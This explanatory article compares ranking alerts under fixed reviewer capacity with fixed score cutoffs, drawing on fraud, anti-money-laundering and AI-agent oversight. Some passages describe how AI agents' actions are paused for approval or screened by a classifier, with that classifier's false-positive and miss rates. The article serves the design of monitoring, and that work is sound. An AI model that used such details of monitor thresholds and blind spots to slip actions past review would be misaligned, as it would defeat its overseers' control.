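# Ranking alerts under fixed reviewer capacity instead of using fixed score cutoffs

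## Alerts, scores and the people who review them

In alert review, people check items that an automated system has marked as possibly harmful. Banks review card payments and transfers that may launder money, and security teams review signs of network intrusion. More recently, companies and programmers have begun to review the actions of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands or operating other software. An *alert* is a single marked item, such as a payment, a security event or an action that an agent proposes to take. The system usually attaches a *score*, a number expressing how likely the item is to be harmful.

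Software can score millions of payments a day, but a person needs minutes to review each one. An organisation with more alerts than its staff can check must decide which ones to leave unreviewed. It can set a score in advance and review every alert above it, or rank the alerts and work down from the top until staff time runs out. The two methods may select similar alerts on a quiet day but very different ones on a busy day.

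### One alert in a bank

Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, describe how retail banks usually handle a card payment. A machine learning model scores the payment as it comes in. The system then applies rules that combine the score with the bank's business considerations, and raises an alert if the payment meets the conditions. Most alerts go to customers as a message on their phone. If the payment is not eligible for that route or the customer never answers, a fraud specialist takes over. The specialist checks internal and external records, compares the payment with past patterns, perhaps calls the account holder, and decides whether it was fraud. If no specialist has time for the alert, the bank drops it or sometimes moves it to a backlog. Shen and Kurshan report that in some cases the alerts dropped during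 overloaded periods amount to well over 30% of capacity.

Money-laundering alerts move more slowly and end in a different kind of decision, which is whether the bank will file a suspicious activity report with the government. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners from the FFIEC, a council of US financial regulators, describes the stages. (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law.) A monitoring system or an employee flags unusual activity. An investigator researches the customer and writes up a conclusion, and then one person or a committee makes the final decision. The bank should record its reasons whether or not it files.

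An inheritance or a house sale can trigger an alert, so an alert alone does not establish suspicion. The 30-day deadline for filing a report begins only when a review finds the activity suspicious, but the manual expects banks to finish reviews within a reasonable time. It also expects them to match staff to their risk and transaction volume. U.S. Bank instead adjusted its alerts to fit its staff, and regulators penalized it for doing so.

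### One alert from an AI agent

*Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, gives a small example of the agent version. A customer-support agent receives a request to cancel order 123. The developer has marked the cancellation tool as needing approval, so when the model calls the tool, the software records an interruption and pauses the run before the order is canceled. It returns the pending request with a saved copy of the run's state. Someone approves or rejects the request, and the run continues from where it stopped. If the reviewer is away, the developer can store the saved state and resume the run later.

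Here the harm has not happened yet and waiting delays the work, whereas a laundering investigator usually reviews money that has already moved.

In OpenAI's example, the cancellation stops for approval because the developer required it for every action of that type, not because of a score. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, relies more on automated judgment. Simple rules let routine actions through, and a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) checks the rest and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this check would replace approval prompts as the default on several plans from August 2026, partly because users were approving 97% of the prompts, many of them probably by reflex. The agent can still ask a person for permission after a block, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three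 blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

A verdict of "block" or "allow" is enough to stop an action, but ranking a hundred pending actions requires a finer score.

### What a score means and how to judge the alerts

A score is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequency, so about 20% of the items scored 0.2 turn out to be harmful. Many useful scores are not calibrated. The fraud model in Shen and Kurshan's experiments gives scores from 1 to 99, but a payment scored 80 doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being fraudulent.

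A fraud score does not need to be calibrated if it is used only to rank cases. *The fraud loss for selecting the model complexity in fraud detection* (Brant and Haff, 2021) considers an investigator who can check only *k* cases and wants to find as many frauds as possible. The best choice is the *k* cases with the highest probability of fraud, and any score that puts the cases in the same order selects the same ones. Calibration becomes necessary when someone multiplies the score by a sum of money, because any error in the probability carries over to the product.

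A *false alarm* is an alert that turns out to be harmless. Three ratios describe how well a system separates harmful items from harmless ones:

- *Precision* is the share of alerts that are harmful.
- *Recall* is the share of all harmful items that the system marks.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of all harmless items that the system marks.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. A system with a false positive rate of 1% can produce alerts that are 99% false if the *base rate*, the proportion of harmful items among everything it scores, is low enough.

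The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, lists about 17.06 million fraudulent payments among the 111.05 billion made with European cards in 2024. That is a base rate of 0.015%, or roughly 154 per million. Suppose a system marks 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of a million payments, it marks about 139 fraudulent ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so a reviewer would have to open about 73 alerts, on average, to find one fraud. Precision is 1.4%, even though the system classifies 99% of all payments correctly.

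In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *b r* / (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

When *b* is very small, better recall barely raises the share of alerts that are genuine. In the card example, perfect recall would add 15 true alerts to about 10,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be genuine at 90% recall, the system could flag no more than about one in 7,200 legitimate payments. Axelsson made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which found that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector. An earlier version of the paper, Axelsson (1999), estimated that a useful intrusion detector needs a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000.

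The same arithmetic applies to agents, though the base rate is harder to find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of its two-stage classifier. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage to recheck the flagged actions cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 real dangerous actions.

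Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would mark about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, along with 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would mark about 8 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones. If a person reviewed every action marked by both stages, about 2% of them would be dangerous. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, the share would rise to about 17%.

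In some systems, most alerts are correct. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding *money mules*, people whose accounts are used to move criminal money. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts, up from 61% under the older rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to about 269 a month.

A model can have high precision but very low recall. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares a rule-based system, whose alerts would far exceed what investigators could handle, with a machine learning model tuned for high precision. The model cut the workload by roughly three orders of magnitude, to a level a small team could manage, but at that setting it found only about 3.8% of the laundering. Under hypothetical staffing assumptions of 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift,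 one analyst could review 18 alerts a day.

### Precision among the top *k*

For a team that can check only 100 alerts a day, precision matters mainly among the 100 highest-ranked alerts. This measure, called *precision among the top k*, is the share of the *k* highest-ranked items that are harmful. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* gives an example using simulated card payments, with *k* set to 100. On the first test day, 26 of the 100 highest-ranked payments were fraudulent, a precision of 0.26.

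The score is low partly because the day had only 55 frauds left to find. Even a perfect ranking would have scored 0.55, because the other 45 places would have gone to legitimate payments. The 26 frauds detected within the day's capacity give a recall of 47%.

Several fraudulent payments on one card should count as one find, because an investigator who calls a cardholder goes through all the recent payments on the card. Counted by card, the top 100 for the same day include 24 of the 50 compromised cards.

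Names for these measures vary between fields. The "yield rate" in the money-mule work is precision. In *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026), a comparison of ways to build queues for anti-money-laundering (AML) teams, "yield@budget" is recall, the share of all harmful items that falls within the team's capacity.

### The two rules

Under the first rule, a *fixed cutoff*, reviewers check every item whose score is above a set value, whatever the workload. According to Shen and Kurshan, banks typically derive the value from historical data while developing the scoring model and keep it until they retrain the model. Under the FFIEC manual, bank management should be able to explain its thresholds and should test them periodically.

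The second rule starts from *review capacity*, the number of reviews, or minutes of review, available in a period. The team ranks the items and reviews the top *k*, where *k* is whatever capacity allows. The score of the last item reviewed is the *capacity cutoff*. Nobody chooses it directly, and it changes from day to day with the alerts and staffing. Under a fixed cutoff, the number of reviews changes instead.

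The most common alternative to ranking by probability is ranking by *expected loss*, the probability that an item is harmful multiplied by the loss if it is.

### An example with four groups of alerts

An invented example helps compare the rules. A team receives 1,000 alerts on a normal day and can review 100. Each review takes 10 minutes and costs $20. The alerts fall into four groups, and the scores are calibrated, so the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

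| Group | Alerts per day | Probability of harm | Loss if harmful | Expected loss per alert | Expected loss, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.50 | $1,000 | $500 | $10,000 |
| B | 60 | 0.20 | $500 | $100 | $6,000 |
| C | 100 | 0.05 | $10,000 | $500 | $50,000 |
| D | 820 | 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 | $8,200 |

Group A might be payments that closely match a known fraud, and group C might be large transfers that are nearly always legitimate. For an agent, C might be changes to a live customer database, which are usually harmless but cause large losses when they go wrong. An alert in A is ten times as likely to be harmful as one in C, but a harmful item in C costs ten times as much, so the expected loss is $500 for both.

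On an average day, about 35 of the 1,000 alerts are harmful: 10 in group A, 12 in B, 5 in C and 8 in D. Reviewing all 1,000 would take about 167 hours and cost $20,000, and more than 96% would be false alarms. The team can review 100 a day, which takes just under 17 hours and costs $2,000. With no review at all, the expected loss is $74,200 a day, two thirds of it from group C.

The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful item they open and prevent the whole loss. Real reviewers do worse, so the savings in the example are upper limits.

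## Fixed cutoff or fixed number of reviews: what each rule decides

If the team in the example could buy as many reviews as it wanted at $20 each, it would not need to rank its alerts. It could work out for each alert separately whether a review would save more than $20.

### The cutoff when reviews are unlimited

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this calculation. For each possible decision, the decision-maker works out the cost if the item is harmful and if it is harmless, weights the two costs by the probability of each case, and picks the decision with the lowest expected cost.

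For an alert, the decision is whether to review or skip. A review costs *c* whether the alert turns out to be harmful or harmless, because the reviewer has to open it either way. Skipping a harmless alert costs nothing. Skipping a harmful one costs *L*, the loss that a review would have prevented. If the probability of harm is *p*, then:

expected cost of reviewing = (1 − *p*) *c* + *p c* = *c*

expected cost of skipping = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p L* = *p L*

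The team should therefore review when *p L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*L*.

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) applies the formula to payments, taking the amount paid as the loss. In its example, a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs €100 on average and investigating it costs €10, so the bank should investigate, although the payment is probably legitimate. The cutoff for this payment is a 1% probability of fraud. It would be 10% for a €100 payment, and a €10 payment would never be worth investigating.

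The cost-based rule therefore has a single cutoff in money rather than in probability, because the team compares every alert's expected loss with the same cost of review. From here on, the score in the example is the expected loss and the fixed cutoff is $20. Groups A, B and C pass, at $500, $100 and $500 an alert, and group D fails at $10, so 180 alerts are worth reviewing. Reviewing them all would take 30 hours, cost $3,600 and prevent $66,000 of the $74,200 expected loss.

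The result depends on calibrated probabilities, as Höppner and colleagues point out, and on counting all the costs. They suggest that a bank could include the inconvenience to cardholders when it questions a payment. If every review in the example also caused $100 of delay and annoyance, *c* would be $120 and group B would no longer be worth reviewing.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But the bank's cash flow is the same after any refusal, so the two costs should be equal. A review team would make a similar mistake if it counted the cost of reviewers' time only for false alarms, on the grounds that the losses prevented by reviewing genuine alerts covered the cost of those reviews. Its cutoff would be *c*/(*c* + *L*) instead of *c*/*L*. The difference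 is tiny when the loss is much larger than the cost of a review, but it matters when the two are close.

### Adding a limit on reviews

The team can review only 100 alerts a day, so it has to skip 80 that would be worth the cost of reviewing. Let *v* be the loss that reviewing an alert would prevent, let *c* be the cost of the review, and let *x* be 1 if the team reviews the alert and 0 if it doesn't. The team wants to maximize the sum of *x*(*v* − *c*) over all alerts while reviewing at most *k* of them, here 100.

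A *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, replaces the limit of 100 reviews with a hypothetical extra fee for each review. The team then maximises the sum of *x*(*v* − *c* − λ), so it can again decide each alert separately, reviewing those for which *v* > *c* + λ. We raise λ until the team wants no more reviews than it has capacity for.

With no fee, the team in the example wants 180 reviews. Above a fee of $80, group B is not worth reviewing and the team wants 120. At $480, groups A and C break even, and above that the team wants no reviews. There is no fee at which the team prefers exactly 100 reviews, but at $480 it neither gains nor loses by reviewing the alerts in A and C, so it can pick any 100 of those 120.

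Gaps like this are a known limitation of the method. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* shows that multipliers work for any objective function, including discontinuous ones. They may fail to find a solution, but any solution they do find is correct.

A 101st review would prevent a loss of $500, which equals the cost of a review plus the fee. This is the *value of one more review*. Economists call it the shadow price of capacity, but when the calculation includes the cost of using the capacity, as it does here, they deduct that cost, which gives $480.

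| Reviews per day | Loss prevented | Cost of reviews | Net saving | Loss the next review would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 | $500 |
| 120 | $60,000 | $2,400 | $57,600 | $100 |
| 180 | $66,000 | $3,600 | $62,400 | $10 |
| 300 | $67,200 | $6,000 | $61,200 | $10 |

The first 20 extra reviews are worth $500 each, and the next 60 are worth $100 each. These 80 reviews would take a little over 13 hours of staff time, cost $1,600 and prevent $16,000 in losses. A manager can't tell this just from knowing that the team is fully occupied.

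With capacity for 300 reviews, ranking alone would lead the team to review too many alerts. After groups A, B and C, it would use its last 120 reviews on group D, paying $2,400 to prevent $1,200 in losses. To avoid this, the team also needs the $20 cutoff as a minimum.

*Optimal Individualized Treatments in Resource-Limited Settings* (2016) proves that when a clinic can treat only a limited share of its patients, it is optimal to treat everyone whose expected benefit is above a cutoff. The cutoff is the level of benefit at which capacity would run out, or zero if zero is higher. When capacity is short, the clinic chooses at random among patients exactly at the cutoff. For alerts, with the cost of review already deducted from the benefit, the team uses the higher of the cost cutoff and the capacity cutoff. *Targeting resources efficiently and justifiably by combining causal machine learning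 and theory* states the same idea as a procedure for a health programme, in which people are offered the programme in order of benefit per unit of cost until the budget runs out or the next person's benefit is less than the cost.

A team doesn't need to know its capacity in advance to use a ranking. *A New Perspective on Classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) proves that a team should take tasks in descending order of expected payoff even when the number of available workers is uncertain. Suppose the team is certain to complete one review and has a 60% chance of completing another. Taking a $500 alert before a $100 one prevents $560 in losses on average, while the reverse order prevents $400. Swapping any pair into descending order never lowers the expected total, so full descending order is best.

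### When the two rules select the same alerts

If *N* alerts arrive in a day and a share *S*(*t*) of them score above a cutoff *t*, then *N* × *S*(*t*) alerts are above the cutoff. If volume, the mix of scores and capacity never changed, the team could choose *t* so that this number equalled its capacity, *k*. Reviewing every alert above *t* would then be the same as reviewing the top *k*.

The two rules select different alerts when any of these quantities changes, because a fixed cutoff keeps the score required for review constant and lets the workload vary, while a ranking matches the workload to reviewer capacity and lets the required score vary. If two reviewers are off sick, a fixed cutoff still requires the same reviews from fewer people, while a ranking leaves out the lowest-ranked alerts that the full team would have reviewed.

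Even when the averages are stable, a fixed cutoff and a fixed number of reviews will select different numbers of alerts on many days. If each of 1,000 daily alerts independently has a 10% chance of passing the cutoff, an average of 100 will pass per day, but the count will be below 90 or above 110 on roughly one day in four.

It can also be hard to tell which rule an organisation is using, because a fixed cutoff may have started as a capacity cutoff. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints*, a health economics paper, suggests that a health service could set the hip or knee score at which doctors refer patients for joint replacement so that a feasible number qualify. Patients would see the score as a medical standard, even though the service had chosen it to match the number of operations its hospitals could perform at the time. If the service later expanded, the old score would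 no longer match its capacity.

A fixed cutoff also doesn't determine which alerts to review when more pass than the staff can handle. If nobody ranks them, the staff may review them in order of arrival. In the example, reviewing the first 100 of the 180 alerts above $20 would prevent about $36,700 in losses on average. Reviewing the 100 with the highest expected loss would prevent $50,000, about 36% more, with the same scores and staff.

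Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a gain in the same direction in a simulated hospital with 500 synthetic patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. One policy gave slots and beds to patients above a fixed risk threshold until none were left. The other used the same predictions to rank patients by how much a slot or bed would help them, and achieved 18–25% more benefit. Its advantage grew as capacity tightened. The second policy both ranked patients and replaced risk with expected benefit, so the gain can't be credited to ranking alone. Ferzana presents the simulation as a demonstration of the idea.

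### Choosing from a stream

A team cannot rank a full day's alerts until they have all arrived. At 9 a.m., nobody knows whether a payment with an expected loss of $300 will be among the day's top 100. If alerts can wait, the team can keep them in a queue and re-rank it as new ones come in, though it must then decide how to handle backlog and deadlines. If the bank must release or stop the payment within seconds, the team needs a cutoff that it can apply on arrival.

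Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021) study this situation in *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*. In their model, payments arrive at random, at a rate that varies over the day. An inspector who never makes mistakes can check each payment only as it arrives. Their *k* is the share of expected payments that the inspector can check, so with 100 reviews for 1,000 alerts, *k* would be 0.1.

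The best fixed cutoff is the (1 − *k*) quantile of the scores, the value that a share *k* of payments exceed. If the inspector can check 10% of payments, this is the 90th percentile. It is the lowest cutoff that, on average, flags no more payments than the inspector can check.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the inspector can review 10% of payments and 65% of frauds score above the 90th percentile. With the cutoff at that percentile, the inspector finds 65% of frauds. A lower cutoff that passes 20% of payments might have 80% of frauds above it, but capacity runs out halfway through and the inspector finds only 40%. If a higher cutoff passes 5% of payments and 45% of frauds score above it, the inspector finds 45% and half the capacity goes unused.

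The cutoff can also change during the day according to the time and the number of inspections left. An inspector with one inspection left in the morning should save it for a very suspicious payment. By evening the cutoff should be lower, and at the end of the day it reaches zero, because an unused inspection is worth nothing in this model. A team that pays $20 per inspection should not lower the cutoff below $20.

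Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested a fixed cutoff and a changing one on real online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent and about 3,200 arrived each day. Their benchmark was ranking all of a day's payments at the end of the day, which is impossible if payments cannot wait. With capacity for up to 20% of payments, the changing cutoff detected a share of frauds within 0.01 of the benchmark. The fixed cutoff was within 0.05, so on ordinary days a team that sets it at the right quantile misses at most about five more frauds in every hundred than the benchmark would.

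Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, explain why an adaptive policy does better. They consider someone who sees *n* candidates one at a time, can select only a limited number, and cannot go back. They measure how far the total value selected falls short of what the person could have obtained by seeing and ranking everyone first. This shortfall generally grows in proportion to √*n* if the person fixes the probability of accepting each kind of candidate in advance, but it stays below a fixed limit, however large *n* becomes, if the person adjusts to the number of places and candidates remaining.

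Policies fixed in advance tend to use up the places too soon because they don't adjust after an early run of good candidates. The adaptive policy that Arlotto and Gurvich propose depends only on the ratio of remaining places to remaining candidates. In the example with capacity for 150 reviews, it would always accept $500 alerts, but would accept $100 alerts only while the remaining capacity was at least 15% of the remaining arrivals.

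A shortfall that grows with √*n* becomes a smaller share of the total as *n* increases. With four times as many alerts and four times the capacity, the shortfall roughly doubles, so its share falls by about half. This is consistent with the small gap on the payment data. But both analyses assume that the distribution of scores is known and stays the same.

Dervovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times*, estimate the distribution and the arrival rate from past days instead. They value each payment at its fraud probability times its amount. They tested the resulting cutoffs on the same online payment data, using 114 days for training and 69 for testing. From about 15 inspections a day upward, the changing cutoffs captured more fraudulent money than checking the first payments the classifier flags until capacity runs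 out, and more than picking the largest flagged payments after the day is over. Only a selection made with full knowledge of the frauds did better.

### A quiet day, a surge and a drift in scores

The next table applies both rules to the four groups of alerts under different conditions. The team can always do 100 reviews. With the fixed cutoff, it reviews alerts above $20 in order of arrival until it runs out of time. With the ranking, it waits until the day's alerts are all in, then reviews the 100 with the highest expected loss. The dollar figures are true average losses prevented, even where the scores are wrong.

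| Day | Alerts | Alerts scored above $20 | Loss prevented, fixed cutoff | Loss prevented, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 180 | $36,700 | $50,000 |
| Quiet: every group halves | 500 | 90 | $33,000 | $33,100 |
| Surge: every group grows by half | 1,500 | 270 | $36,700 | $50,000 |
| Surge: 300 extra alerts in group B | 1,300 | 480 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Drift: all odds of harm overstated 2.5 times | 1,000 | 1,000 | $7,400 | $50,000 |
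| Drift: group D scored 0.60 instead of 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $7,400 | $1,000 |

On the quiet day, the team has time for every alert worth reviewing. It reviews 90 alerts under the fixed cutoff. Under the ranking, it also reviews 10 alerts from group D, which costs $200 and prevents $100 in losses.

When every group grows by half, reviewing all 270 alerts above the cutoff would take 45 hours. The organisation should review them all if it can find the staff, because the 170 reviews beyond the top 100 would cost $3,400 and prevent another $49,000 in losses. If it can review only 100, choosing them by rank is much better than taking them in order of arrival.

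But ranking also makes the surge easy to miss. The team works its usual hours and prevents its usual $50,000, while the number of worthwhile alerts it skips rises from 80 to 170. Under the fixed cutoff, the team would notice the change because unopened alerts would pile up. A team that ranks has to count the skipped alerts above $20 to notice it. If the alerts' values were spread more evenly than in these four groups, the team could also watch the capacity cutoff rise.

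The 300 extra alerts in group B do more harm under the fixed cutoff than under the ranking, which places them all below groups A and C. Under the cutoff, they all pass $20 and are treated the same as alerts worth five times as much, so a reviewer working in order of arrival reaches fewer of the large ones. Someone could exploit this to hide a large fraudulent transfer by setting off many medium-sized alerts first.

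Scores can also drift while the alerts stay the same. A common cause is training a model on data with a larger proportion of harmful items than it receives in use, which multiplies the estimated odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by a constant. Elkan derives the correction, which assumes that only the base rate differs and that harmful and harmless items otherwise look the same. Without the correction, odds overstated 2.5 times raise group D's estimated probability of harm from 1% to about 2.5% and its expected loss to about $25 an alert, so all 1,000 alerts pass the $20 cutoff. The ranking hardly changes. Group C moves ahead of group A, but both are truly worth $500 an alert.

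The same scores could be accurate if harmful items really had become more common. Group D would then be worth reviewing at $20 an alert, and the 1,000 reviews required under the fixed cutoff would be justified. The team can tell the two situations apart only by checking how many alerts in a sample are for items that are actually harmful.

Drift can make a cutoff for a stream unreliable, even if the cutoff was derived from capacity, because it is based on a distribution learned on earlier days that today's items may not match. Dervovic and colleagues tested this with simulated arrivals and cutoffs that changed over time. When the arrival rate differed tenfold from the rate in training, the cutoffs lost up to 60% of the achievable reward. When the average value of an item differed tenfold, they lost about 80% with 20 inspections. Smaller differences led to much smaller losses.

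Ranking protects the team only while the drift roughly preserves the order of the alerts. In the last row of the table, a faulty input raises group D's score from 0.01 to 0.60, so each of its 820 alerts appears to be worth $600. They fill the top 100, and the team prevents $1,000 in losses instead of $50,000. Reviewing alerts in order of arrival would do better, because some would come from the other groups.

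## What to rank by: probability, expected loss or value of review

The rankings so far have ordered alerts by expected loss. A team could also rank them by the probability of harm, which many fraud models estimate, or by the size of the possible loss. The three orders give different results with the same four groups of alerts and 100 reviews.

| Rank by | Alerts reviewed | Harmful items among them, on average | Loss prevented |
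|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | All of A and B, 20 of C | 23 | $26,000 |
| Size of the loss | All of C | 5 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss | Any 100 from A and C | 5 to 14 | $50,000 |

Ranking by probability finds the largest number of harmful items, 23, but 12 of them come from group B and cost only $500 each. A manager who judged the team by precision among the top 100 would see 23% under this ranking and at most 14% under expected loss. The manager would then choose to rank by probability, which lets through an extra $24,000 in losses a day.

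Ranking by size gives the same result as ranking by expected loss here only because the team has exactly enough reviews for group C. With 180 reviews, ranking by size would put A and D next, tied at $1,000. Most of the 80 reviews left after group C would go to D, and the team would prevent about $51,700 in losses, compared with $66,000 if it ranked by expected loss.

Counting harmful items makes sense when each one matters about equally. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) judges an insurer's money-laundering model by the share of laundering cases among the top 2%, 4% and 6% of the ranking, with half the weight on 4%. The insurer considered that range realistic for its investigators. The measure ignores the sums involved, which is reasonable if the insurer has to act on every case it finds.

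Expected loss can also mislead, because it leaves out what a review does to honest customers. *FraudFox* (2026), which deals with fraudulent orders, calls multiplying price by fraud score the "straightforward (but wrong)" answer. Its own calculation also includes the profit on honest orders and the costs of investigating an order and annoying a customer. Suppose group C were $10,000 orders with a 10% profit margin, and stopping an order always lost the sale. Letting one through would earn $1,000 with 95% probability and lose $10,000 with 5% probability, an average gain of $450. The seller should let them all through, although each has an expected loss of $500. A quick check would still be worthwhile if it didn't lose the sale.

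### When reviews take different amounts of time

Large transfers may also take longer to check. Suppose each alert in group C takes 30 minutes, the others still take 10, and the team still has 1,000 minutes. The team should now rank by loss prevented per minute, which is $50 for A, $16.67 for C, $10 for B and $1 for D. It reviews all 20 alerts in A, 26 in C and 2 in B, and prevents $23,200 in losses.

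If the team ignored time and ranked by expected loss, A and C would tie. If it started with C, it would review 33 C alerts and one A alert, and prevent $17,000 in losses. Even ranking by probability would prevent more, about $19,000.

Choosing items of different sizes and values to fill a limited space is called the *knapsack problem*. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, point out that sorting by value per unit of cost is only an approximate solution. It can fail because a reviewer can't do part of a review. Suppose 30 minutes remain in a shift, and the two alerts left are one from group C and one that takes 10 minutes and has an expected loss of $200. The 10-minute alert ranks first because reviewing it prevents $20 of loss a minute, but the remaining 20 minutes are too few for the group C alert. The team prevents $200 of loss, when reviewing the group C alert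 instead would have prevented $500.

Ranking by value per minute falls short of the best selection by at most the value of one alert. If reviewers could split alerts, this ranking would be exactly right, so the result with splitting is an upper limit on what any selection can achieve. In the 1,000-minute example, the team would spend its last 20 minutes on two thirds of a C alert, bringing the total loss prevented to $23,333. The $23,200 prevented without splitting is therefore at most $133 short of the best selection, and here it is the best. The ranking is a poor approximation only when capacity covers just a few long reviews.

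A computer can find the best selection exactly if all the alerts have arrived and the review times are whole minutes. It takes the alerts one at a time and updates the best selection for every time limit from 1 to 1,000 minutes, which takes about a million small steps for 1,000 alerts. But the best selection can change with the time limit in ways that no single ranking can match. In the two-alert example, the team should review the short alert if it has 10 minutes and only the long one if it has 30. A team that doesn't know how much time it will have still needs a ranking, and value per minute is a sensible basis for one.

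### Training a model to rank

Teams commonly train a model to estimate probabilities and then sort the alerts. Vanderschueren and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because training gives as much weight to the probabilities of alerts that nobody will open as to those near the top.

They treat capacity as a random variable *W*, the number of tasks that the staff complete. Someone reaches the task in position *j* with probability *w*ⱼ = P(*W* ≥ *j*), which falls as *j* rises. If *r*ⱼ is the payoff of the task in that position, then:

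expected profit = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Sorting by payoff maximises this sum, which has the same form as *discounted cumulative gain*, a standard measure of search-engine rankings that gives less weight to lower results. Vanderschueren and colleagues could therefore use LambdaMART, a method for training search rankings, and replace its usual discounts with the probabilities *w*ⱼ. Training then gives more weight to the positions that staff are likely to reach.

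They tested this on 14 datasets, of which seven came from credit scoring, three from fraud detection, two from direct marketing and two from predicting which customers will leave. They assumed that capacity varied around a median of 100 tasks, so that staff would reach the 10th position in the ranking 99% of the time, the 100th half the time and the 1,000th about 1% of the time. All four models used gradient-boosted decision trees.

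| Model trained to | Training uses payoffs | Expected precision | Expected profit | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | No | 0.496 | 0.212 | 0.942 |
| Classify | Yes | 0.587 | 0.294 | 0.908 |
| Rank | No | 0.656 | 0.247 | 0.937 |
| Rank | Yes | 0.609 | 0.359 | 0.934 |

Expected precision and expected profit weight each position by *w*ⱼ, while average precision is a conventional measure that covers the whole list. Adding payoffs to the classifier's training raised its expected profit by 39%. The model trained with payoffs to rank had an expected profit 22% higher than that of the classifier trained with payoffs, so adding payoffs mattered more than switching from classification to ranking. The model with the best average precision had the lowest expected profit.

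The comparison doesn't seem to include the simplest alternative, multiplying an ordinary classifier's probability by the amount at stake. The 22% advantage might be smaller against that baseline. The capacity distribution was also assumed rather than drawn from any team's workload, and every task took the same amount of work.

*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) also builds the capacity limit into training, but it counts cases and ignores money. In its credit card data, with 200 future defaulters among 10,000 clients and capacity to review 600, the method finds about 60 defaulters. Choosing 600 clients at random would find 12. An ordinary classifier finds fewer than one at its default cutoff, which flags almost nobody. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary model that ranks the clients so that the bank can review the top 600. Training with the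 limit still helped in that comparison, most of all when defaults were rare. If a model has no settings to tune, the two approaches are identical.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, explain why familiar measures can pick the wrong model. AUROC, a common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. They prove that, for a given base rate, AUROC depends only on recall averaged over every possible review budget, so performance when reviewers can check 80% of items counts as much as performance when they can check 5%. They compared two ways of finding small language models' wrong answers to mathematics problems. One was the model's own verdict on its answer, and the other was a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. On one model and dataset, the two methods' AUROCs did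 not clearly differ, yet the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors when reviewers could check only 5% of answers. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, the probe's advantage at 5% ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points.

### Ranking by what a review would change

*Review value* is the expected loss that a review would prevent. It equals the full expected loss only if the reviewer always spots the problem and can still prevent the whole loss. Timing alone can make review value much lower than expected loss. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where nobody can reverse a completed transfer. In 2025 the official recovery scheme returned only about 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. A $1,000 transfer with a 20% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of $200. A review before the transfer could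 prevent up to $200 of that loss, but a review afterwards could recover only about $18 at that recovery rate.

In the four-group example, suppose reviewers prevent 90% of the losses in A, B and D but only 10% in C, because the large frauds are well disguised. Reviewing an alert is then worth $450 in A, $90 in B, $50 in C and $9 in D. Ranking by review value puts B ahead of C and prevents $15,400 with 100 reviews. Ranking by expected loss treats A and C as equal and prevents between $5,000 and $13,000, depending on which of their alerts the team reviews.

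Those percentages are hard to estimate because a team sees what happened to an alert either with a review or without one, never both. Marketing researchers have the same problem when they decide who should get a discount, because some customers would have bought anyway. *Metalearners for Ranking Treatment Effects* (Vanderschueren, Verbeke and colleagues, 2024) uses data from randomised trials to train models that rank customers by the effect of the offer. Models trained to order the whole list did better than models trained to estimate each customer's effect separately in 20 of 30 comparisons.

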